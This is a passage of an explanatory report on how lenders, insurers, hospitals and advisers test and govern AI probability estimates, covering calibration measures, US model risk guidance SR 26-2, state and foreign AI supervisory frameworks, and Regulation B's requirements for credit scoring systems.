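# Procurement and deployment standards for AI probability estimates in credit, insurance, medicine and investment advice

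## What makes a probability estimate good enough to act on?

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of a specified outcome in a particular case within a set time, such as a 4% chance that a borrower defaults within twelve months. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and investment advisers buy or build software that produces these estimates. Most of this software consists of statistical models fitted to past cases with known outcomes.

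In lending, the estimate is a probability of default, which lenders use in deciding whether to lend, at what rate and up to what limit. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lists these uses in its guidance *Credit risk* (2026), along with provisioning (setting money aside for expected losses). For loans to companies and other banks, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the Basel rules, defines the estimate more specifically as the one-year probability of default for the internal grade to which the bank has assigned the borrower.

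Insurers decide whether to accept a customer, and at what price, based on how likely the customer is to claim. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, notes that people often confuse insurance scores with credit scores. Both draw on credit reports, but an insurance score predicts claims rather than repayment. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 92% of 93 health insurers, 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers use AI or machine learning somewhere in their operations, or plan to use or explore it. Those figures include marketing and claims handling, so the share that uses it to price risk is presumably lower.

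A hospital may use the estimated chance that a patient will deteriorate to decide whom a doctor sees first, or the estimated chance that a tumor is malignant to choose the operation. An investment adviser may tell a client how likely a savings plan is to fall short, and the client may then save more, retire later or take more risk.

A buyer can check a tool that estimates probabilities both before signing a contract (procurement) and while staff act on its estimates (deployment). The CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, divides a supplier relationship into planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. During the first three stages, which are procurement, the evidence comes mostly from other people's cases, although the Basel Committee also wants banks to be able to run a supplier's model on their own portfolios. Once the tool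 is in use, the buyer can check it against its own outcomes, but these arrive slowly. A lender, for example, has to wait a year to check a twelve-month default probability. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) makes the same distinction in medicine. It recommends that, before clinical use, developers test the probabilities and set up the records of inputs, predictions and outcomes needed for later monitoring.

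### Scores and probabilities

Much of what these sectors buy is risk scores, numbers that rank cases by risk. A risk score is a probability estimate only if users can read its scale as a frequency. The best-known American credit score, produced by the company FICO, fails that test by design. FICO states that the score ranks borrowers and is not meant to provide "a specific, fixed estimate of credit risk". At any given time, borrowers who score 760 will repay more reliably than borrowers who score 700, but both groups' repayment rates change with the economy. FICO's data show that the odds of repayment at a given score peaked in the first years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when government stimulus and lenders' leniency held defaults down, and then fell.

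VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* (2023) describes a competing score in the same terms. The Cleveland Fed's *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score* adds that a person's score can change when only other people's behavior has changed. Score companies have an interest in presenting such movement as normal. Breeden and Parker (2009) had the opposite interest, because they were promoting a rival method, but they reported much the same thing. During the financial crisis, they wrote, most standard scores kept ranking borrowers correctly but failed to predict the odds of default.

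A lender that buys a score therefore still has to work out, from recent loans, what default probability a 700 stands for.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on a loan that defaults. If the default probability is p, the expected result per loan is

(1 − p) × $100 − p × $900 = $100 − $1,000 × p

which is zero at p = 0.10. Ten percent is this lender's threshold, the estimate at which its decision changes from lending to refusing.

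Now suppose a model gives 5% to 1,000 applicants, of whom 12% default. The lender expects to gain $50 a loan, or $50,000 in all. It actually earns $88,000 on the 880 who repay and loses $108,000 on the 120 who do not, a loss of $20 a loan. An error of seven percentage points did this because it straddled the threshold. Had the model given 30% to people who default at 37%, the lender would have refused them either way and the error would have cost nothing. (A lender that also sets its interest rate by the estimate has no such safe region, since every value changes a price.)

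*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that the threshold equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. For the lender, a false alarm is a refused applicant who would have repaid ($100) and a miss is a loan that defaults ($900), so the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumor. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). No measure of accuracy can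 settle that disagreement, because it concerns how bad each mistake is. A buyer has to decide how to weigh those mistakes before it can specify how accurate the tool must be.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between estimates and outcomes: of the cases given 10%, about 10% have the outcome. In symbols, with f(X) for the model's estimate and Y = 1 when the outcome occurs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r) = r, for every value r that the model gives.

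The simplest check is whether the estimates are right on average. It divides the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the estimates. The ideal ratio is 1. The lender's 1,000 applicants have a ratio of 120/50, or 2.4. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, the ratio was 1.23, so malignant tumors were 23% more common than the model's estimates implied.

A good average can hide errors that cancel, with estimates too low for safe cases and too high for risky ones. The calibration slope picks these up. An analyst fits the equation

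logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

to the model's estimates p and the observed outcomes. The slope β should be 1 and the intercept α should be 0. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme. With α = 0 and β = 0.63, for instance, cases given 10% have the outcome about 20% of the time, and cases given 90% about 80% of the time. To measure the average error alone, analysts hold β at 1 and estimate only α; a negative value then means that the model overestimates risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, asks for these figures with confidence intervals, and ideally for key subgroups as well, a demand that also matters for fairness.

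A reliability diagram shows calibration across the whole range of estimates. The analyst groups cases by their estimates and plots each group's average estimate on the horizontal axis against its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues draw one from 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that point lies above the diagonal. Rain followed seven (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, so those forecasts were close to right.

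Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between estimate and frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |observed frequency − average estimate|

The expected calibration error (ECE) for the lender's applicants is 0.07. Buyers should know that ECE depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts. Assuming each of the 1920 forecasts sat at the middle of its band, the same forecasts have an ECE of about 0.05 with the original ten bands and about 0.03 with only two. ECE also omits the direction of the error, which matters most to the lender. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues treats the calibration diagram itself, with confidence intervals, as the main tool.

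The Brier score takes each case separately and averages the squared distance between the estimate and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not.

A lower Brier score is better, and on average the true probabilities score best. The score also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome. A model that gives everyone the base rate b scores b × (1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the cases have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. Analysts therefore often report a scaled version, which divides the model's score by b × (1 − b) and subtracts the result from 1, so that 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect.

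The Brier score can also make a costly error look small. An estimate of 5% for the lender's applicants scores 0.1105, and the correct estimate of 12% scores 0.1056. The difference is only about 0.005 (0.07 squared), but the lender loses $20,000 on 1,000 loans that it would have refused if it had seen the 12% estimate.

### Why ranking power is not enough

Ranking power is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. A model that ranks no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1.

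The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal the lender's problem. If a model's estimates are all seven points too low, adding seven points to each would correct them without changing the ranking or the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but anyone following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

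*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a British study of 2 million patients that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. A buyer who chose by AUC would have picked Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men.

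Calibration alone is also a poor guide. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a model that gives every case the base rate is calibrated by definition. If 8% of a lender's applicants default, a lender using such a model would approve every applicant, at an average gain of $20, because the model cannot distinguish the ones to refuse.

### When the population changes

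A model that is calibrated for one population may not be calibrated for the buyer's. A model developed at a university hospital, which sees more severe cases, can overestimate risk at a regional hospital. Differences in how sites take measurements can also make estimates less accurate. If a developer fits a very flexible model to too few cases, its estimates reflect chance patterns in those cases and are too extreme for new ones.

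If only the base rate has changed, the model's estimates can be corrected by converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplying by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose a model gave accurate probabilities where 5% of borrowers defaulted, and the lender now uses it where 12% do. Each borrower's odds of default are then about 2.6 times what the model estimates, so an estimate of 4% corresponds to a true probability of about 10%. A lender whose cutoff is 10% should therefore refuse anyone the model puts above about 4%. This correction assumes that defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of characteristics as before and that only their proportions have changed.

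Often more than the base rate differs between the patients a model was developed on and those it is used for. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of obstructive coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centers, 31% of whom had the disease. Researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44% had it. The model's estimates there were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), although the difference in base rates alone would suggest they would be too low. Researchers needed outcome data from Innsbruck to find the direction of the error.

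A model can also lose accuracy over time in the same place. This is called drift, and it happens when the population, the data or the model changes. The shifting meaning of a FICO score is an example. The usual remedy is recalibration, which uses local outcome data to adjust the model's outputs so that they match observed frequencies. The common method fits α and β as above and applies them to new estimates. This keeps the cases in the same order, so improving the model's ranking power requires refitting it.

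Checking calibration and correcting it both require data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, but caution that the right number needs more research. At a 5% default rate, a lender would need about 4,000 loans to observe 200 defaults.

### One estimate among many

The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that an 80% forecast of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. Over the long run, it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast. Estimates for borrowers and patients work the same way. Among 20 applicants who each have a true default probability of 5%, two or more will default about a quarter of the time by luck alone, so two defaults would give a lender almost no evidence about whether a 5% estimate is accurate. Among 1,000 such applicants, 120 defaults would be too many to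 explain by that kind of luck, although a recession that hits many borrowers at once might cause them.

There is an old dispute over whether an individual has a true probability of an event. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the example of Alice, whose life insurer wants her chance of dying within twelve months. The insurer can count deaths among 65-year-old women with high blood pressure. It could also take account of her weight, job or marital status, but each choice gives a different answer, and a group that matches her in every known respect is too small to estimate her risk from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that it is not really a problem, because whoever models the case constructs the probabilities. A buyer can use the conclusion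 of Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) without taking sides. It holds that forecasts can be tested against outcomes across many cases, but should not be judged as estimates of one person's "objective" risk.

Roth and colleagues describe a procedure for reconciling two models that disagree. If the models disagree substantially about many people, an analyst can find a large group for which their average predictions also differ, then count how often the predicted outcome occurred in that group. At least one model must be wrong about the group, and correcting its predictions there makes that model more accurate overall. Repeating this step leads the models to agree on nearly everyone. A lender choosing between two suppliers could do this with its own past loans. For the few people on whom the models still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting an expert panel or using whichever estimate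 favors the person.

### Probabilities from a general language model

Developers fitted each of the models discussed so far to one outcome in one population. They train general language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on broad text and sell them for many uses. Anyone can describe a loan applicant to one of these models and ask for the chance of default. Cruz and colleagues describe two ways to get a probability from such a model.

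The first is to ask for one. The model writes "0.08" or "8%" in its answer, and this is a stated probability. The second uses the way the model produces text. At each step it gives a weight to every possible next word or word fragment (a token) and picks from among them. The user poses a multiple-choice question, say with A for "defaults within twelve months" and B for "does not", and reads off the weights on the two letters. The token probability is then

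P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If A has a weight of 0.06 and B has 0.54, with the rest spread over other words, the estimate is 0.06/0.60, or 10%. Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position in the list, so Cruz and colleagues ask the question with the options in every order and average the results. The method works only if the supplier's interface returns the weights. If it returns only text, the buyer can use only the probability written in the model's answer.

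One set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once. A fitted model gets its population from its training data, but a language model has to get it from the question. Cruz and colleagues therefore begin each question by stating that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018. A lender would have to specify which borrowers, which year and what counts as a default. The probability a language model states can also differ from its token probability for the same applicant, so the lender has to decide which of the two its staff will use, and test that one.

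## What must a bank show before it relies on a model?

The tests described so far can show a bank that a model's estimates are wrong. The bank also needs someone to run the tests, someone with the authority to withdraw a model that fails, and a way to notice when a branch starts using the model for a different kind of loan. Model risk management is the set of rules that covers these needs and governs how the bank builds, validates, approves, monitors and retires the models it relies on.

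Three federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the current US guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines "model risk" as the potential for financial harm associated with models, including harm from decisions based on their output, so even an accurate model can carry a high risk if staff misuse it.

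### One credit model, from purchase to retirement

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets wants to buy a model that estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting on a personal loan within twelve months. Like the lender in the earlier example, the bank gains $100 on a repaid loan, loses $900 on a default and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. Large banks generally follow the steps below.

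The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing. An entry typically gives the model's owner, supplier, version, purpose and input data, and the decisions that depend on it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies prescribe no format, but they expect enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. Here the bank's pricing and provisioning models will both use the new default probability, so an error in it would affect them too.

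Next the bank decides how much scrutiny the model needs. Under the guidance, this depends largely on materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the model) with purpose (how important that business is). Complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data add to the risk. Many banks turn these judgments into numbered risk tiers. A model that decides on $2 billion of loans a year is highly material and goes into the top tier. If a model only predicts which customers will open a marketing email, it probably isn't highly material, and the bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and check whether its use grows.

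The validators then need a development record. For a model that predicts defaults, it should state which borrowers and years the developer used, what counted as a default, and how the model performed on loans the developer had not fitted it to. A test on loans from a later period is harder to pass than a test on other loans from the same period, because the economy may have changed. In this case the supplier keeps its code secret but discloses that it fitted the model to loans made online in 2021 and 2022.

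In validation, people other than the developers check whether the model is sound and accurate for its planned use. Supervisors have long called the principle behind this "effective challenge", and the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. If the model comes from a supplier, the bank's validators also need to be independent of the lending managers who want to buy it. They normally finish before the bank first uses the model. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the 2026 guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

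The validators first check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its use. The supplier's data worry them because government support held defaults down in 2021 and online borrowers may differ from the bank's own customers. The model is also too complex to judge from its equations. For such models, the agencies suggest benchmarking or interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the output.

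Benchmarking compares the model with another on the same cases. The validators run the supplier's model and the bank's existing scorecard on the bank's loans from 2024. The supplier's model has an AUC of 0.78 and the scorecard 0.74, so the supplier's model ranks borrowers better. If the simpler scorecard had done equally well, the bank would have had little reason to pay for a complex model that it cannot inspect.

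Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. The model gives 1,000 of the 2024 borrowers estimates between 8% and 10%, averaging 9%, so the bank would have approved all of them. It would have expected 90 defaults, but 130 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the count more than about 20 from the expected 90. The bank would have expected to earn $10 a loan on this group but would have lost $30 a loan. The bank has outcomes only for people it approved in 2024, so the test shows little about applicants whom the old scorecard refused and the new model would accept.

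A senior manager or committee then approves the model, rejects it or approves it with conditions. This bank requires the model to be recalibrated on its own loans. Most of the 1,000 borrowers would then receive estimates of about 13%, and the bank would refuse to lend to them. The bank also restricts the model to personal loans of up to $25,000 and sets the size of error that triggers another review.

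The bank starts monitoring the model when staff begin to use its estimates. While waiting for twelve-month outcomes, it tracks the share of borrowers who fall 30 days behind in the first few months, and whether the mix of applicants is changing. If the estimates drift, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply a manual adjustment called an overlay, such as adding two percentage points to every estimate during a recession. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year. The 2026 version sets no interval, and the frequency depends on the model, its importance and the arrival of new data.

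In the second year the supplier releases a new version, and the car loan department asks to use the model too. Under the bank's change control, neither change takes effect automatically. The validators rerun the outcomes analysis on the new version before the bank switches to it. Car loans need further analysis because the earlier tests covered only personal loans, and with a car loan the lender can repossess the car.

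After five years the bank replaces the model. Before switching it off, staff have to find every other model that uses its estimates. They also keep the final version and its records, because loans made using its estimates are still outstanding and customers or examiners may question past decisions. The 2011 guidance included recently retired models in the inventory, while the 2026 guidance mentions only models in use or under development.

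### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The 2011 guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC (2011) issued the same text as a bulletin, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said the guidance applied to every banking organization the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity.

On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026), its Bulletin 2026-13, and withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

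Under the new guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic no longer counts as a model, and neither does rule-based software that isn't based on such a theory. The bank's model for predicting loan defaults is still covered, but a rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy probably isn't.

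The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many models or complex ones, or does business outside traditional community banking. A likely example would be a $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app and uses a machine learning model to choose borrowers. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

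The validation method has changed less. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's comparison of the two texts, notes that the agencies kept the three traditional components: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. They relaxed their approach to independence, so the quality of a validation now depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on the reviewers' position in the bank. This helps a bank too small for a separate validation department, but it also makes it easier for a lending team to check its own work and call the result rigorous.

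Management Solutions also finds firmer expectations for bought models. The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but a bank should still understand how the supplier designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. Even then, the bank or an outside party should validate the model, and the bank should keep comparing the model's estimates with outcomes. If the supplier customizes the model, the bank should document and justify the changes. How much the bank can learn about the origin of the estimates depends on its contract.

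The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. In a footnote, the agencies keep their power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that the hypothetical bank never validated its default model therefore cannot cite the missing validation as a breach of SR 26-2, and would have to argue that lending $2 billion a year on untested estimates is unsafe or breaks a law.

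### The exclusion of generative AI

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions toward a goal, because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. In the same footnote, the agencies state that a bank's risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any excluded tool.

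When a bank fits a statistical model to past loans to estimate an applicant's chance of default, SR 26-2 describes how to test the estimate. Because of the exclusion, it does not cover an estimate that a loan officer gets from a general language model, although that number could have the same effect on the applicant. Under the 2011 definition, the language model's answer would arguably have been a model output too, because it is a quantitative estimate.

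The boundary is also unclear because the agencies do not define "generative". A bank might fine-tune a language model on its own loans and read a default probability from its token weights, without having it write any text. Or it might use a language model only to extract income figures from bank statements for an ordinary default model. The default model is in scope, but the agencies do not explain how to treat errors in the extracted figures.

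In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future". It was to cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described the request as forthcoming in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

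### The OCC's framework for examiners

In the meantime, the OCC acted on its own. On November 4, 2026, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, with a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes an ordinary credit model and does not imply machines that surpass humans. The framework is still aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

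The OCC's framework for examiners carries less weight than SR 26-2. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably do so anyway. Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, although it is not binding.

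The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human review and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
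| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Operational resilience |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

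The OCC also counts human review under oversight, and cybersecurity under resilience.

Examiners are to ask how AI adds to the credit, compliance and operational risks that the bank already manages, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of an error, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a language model that summarizes a loan file would need less control than one whose probability estimate leads the bank to refuse the applicant. The OCC lists credit decisions first among the uses it has in mind.

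Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that could affect a bank's risk assessment, such as whether the bank can reverse and explain a decision. According to the summary, the framework addresses the exclusion in SR 26-2 by saying that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, its reliance on outside suppliers and its non-determinism (the tendency to give different answers to the same question).

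If the hypothetical bank used a language model, the model might give the same applicant a 9% probability of default on Monday and 12% on Tuesday. The bank would approve the loan on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, so validators would have to run each case several times and measure the spread. If the supplier then updated the model, the results on the 2024 loans would describe a version the bank no longer used. Validation at purchase and a yearly review might miss several such updates.

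### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies moved earlier than the OCC, and their reach is wider in some respects. On September 16, 2026, the CSBS released its AI Supervisory Framework, a resource for state examiners. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that examiners may use the framework's questions, documents and risk tiers, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. These are mostly smaller banks, many below the $30 billion mark. According to the CSBS release carried by Targeted News Service, the framework also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies. These include many mortgage and consumer lenders, to which SR 26-2 is not addressed.

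*State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the playbook covers generative AI, while the federal guidance does not. By mid-November, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document its use. A state-chartered bank that asks a language model for default probabilities should therefore be ready to tell an examiner what it uses the tool for, how risky it considers the tool and what records it keeps.

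### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors elsewhere have mostly left language models under their general rules. In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and steps to reduce the remaining risk. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility. The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes models with qualitative output. A language model can therefore qualify whether its output is "8%" or "this applicant looks risky", although the statement does not single out such models.

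Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, so it covers a wider range of probability estimates than SR 26-2 does. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative ones. The guideline covers models through decommissioning, the last step in the hypothetical bank's cycle.

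In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines for AI specifically rather than for models in general. They cover generative AI and AI agents, and would apply to all financial institutions. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Because the rating applies to each use, the same language model could be rated low for drafting emails and high for assessing borrowers.

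| Document | Whom it concerns | Status | General language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Mainly banks above $30 billion | In effect since April 2026 | Excluded, apart from a general duty |
| OCC framework (US) | OCC examiners | Published November 2026 | Covered |
| CSBS framework (US) | State examiners | Published September 2026 | Covered |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Banks with approved internal capital models | In effect since May 2024 | Covered by the broad definition of a model |
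| E-23 (Canada) | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Takes effect May 2027 | Covered by the broad definition of a model |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions | Proposed November 2025 | Named explicitly |

The foreign documents are also guidance rather than legislation. But the PRA and OSFI say they expect firms to follow theirs, and neither promises not to criticize a firm that falls short.

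### Does the US exclusion leave a gap?

Critics of SR 26-2 argue that it withdrew a clear structure just as banks started to need it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether a bank can list every AI tool its staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. It also asks who is accountable if an agent's decisions produce disparate impact, meaning unequal results for a protected group. Under SR 11-7, according to the article, each model had named people responsible for it. The inventory question applies to probability estimates too, because a loan officer who asks a chatbot for an applicant's chance of default adds a model to the lending decision that the validators don't know about.

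Some officials want more than guidance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes state attorneys general who want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance during the year. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator was concerned about AI-related risk more broadly, but those policies could also restrain an examiner who finds untested default estimates.

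The usual reply is that banks are still responsible. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, defends the flexibility of SR 26-2 as an honest response to a technology that is still changing. It warns banks that a contract with a model provider may protect their data but does not control how staff use the answers. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter supervision of low-risk uses. Her position is compatible with strict treatment of credit decisions, which are not low-risk.

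In Protiviti's view, the risks of generative and agentic AI go beyond traditional model risk, and the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, also had limits in addressing them. For example, restoring it would still have left a bank without guidance on how to handle an agent that takes a series of actions.

However, the old method works fairly well for a default probability. The hypothetical bank could give a language model the same 2024 loan files, with the outcomes removed, and count how many of the borrowers the model gave a 9% chance of default went on to default. The bank would not need to know how the model arrived at that number. Conceptual soundness would be much harder to establish, because nobody fitted the model to a defined group of borrowers and the bank cannot examine the relevant training data.

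The replies are therefore right about the duty, but as the critics say, the federal agencies have not jointly explained how to fulfill it. The OCC's framework lists questions for its own examiners, and the CSBS has done the same for the states. Neither requires banks to validate language models, so a bank that skips validation won't know whether that was acceptable until an examiner objects or the loans go bad.

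## What does credit scoring require of a default probability?

Guidance on model risk protects the bank, but credit law also protects the applicant. In the United States, it covers nearly every business that regularly decides on credit, from the largest banks to small online lenders. The main rule is Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B does not exempt generative AI, so a refused applicant has the same rights whether the lender's default probability came from a statistical model, a language model or a loan officer's experience.

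### Four conditions for a scoring system

The regulation recognizes "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring systems and treats every other way of assessing applicants as a judgmental system. Section 1002.2(p) of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* gives four conditions for a sound system:

1. The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
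2. The developers built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
3. They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it loses predictive ability.

A lender may buy such a system. If it has too few loans of its own to validate the system, it must validate it once it has enough. A system that fails validation on the lender's own loans no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still qualifies for others. The CFPB sets no timetable for revalidation, but in its official interpretation it suggests comparing delinquency rates across score intervals, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the validation sample.

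The conditions concern predictive ability and do not mention calibration. This fits the Federal Reserve's past statement to Congress that the basic goal of evaluating credit risk is to separate loans more likely to be repaid from those less likely to be.

A system that fails the conditions can still be legal. The main consequence is that it may not use age as a predictive variable. The Federal Reserve (2010) told lawmakers that age is the only protected characteristic a scoring system may take into account. A sound system may use it as a predictive variable if it does not count against applicants aged 62 or older. If a scorecard gives 12 points to applicants under 25 and 20 points to those aged 25 to 61, it must give older applicants at least 20, and more if the lender's experience with them warrants it.

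A judgmental system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness". For example, a loan officer may ask whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income to repay a long loan, but may not mark the applicant down for being 60. According to BankersOnline, a compliance website for bankers, a lender whose system ignores age does not need to meet the four conditions.

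### Would a language model qualify?

Suppose a lender pastes each application into a general language model, asks for the chance of default within twelve months and rejects anyone whose estimate is above 10%. Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically". The lender might meet that definition by using the same prompt, model version and settings for everyone, but probably not if a loan officer words the question differently each time.

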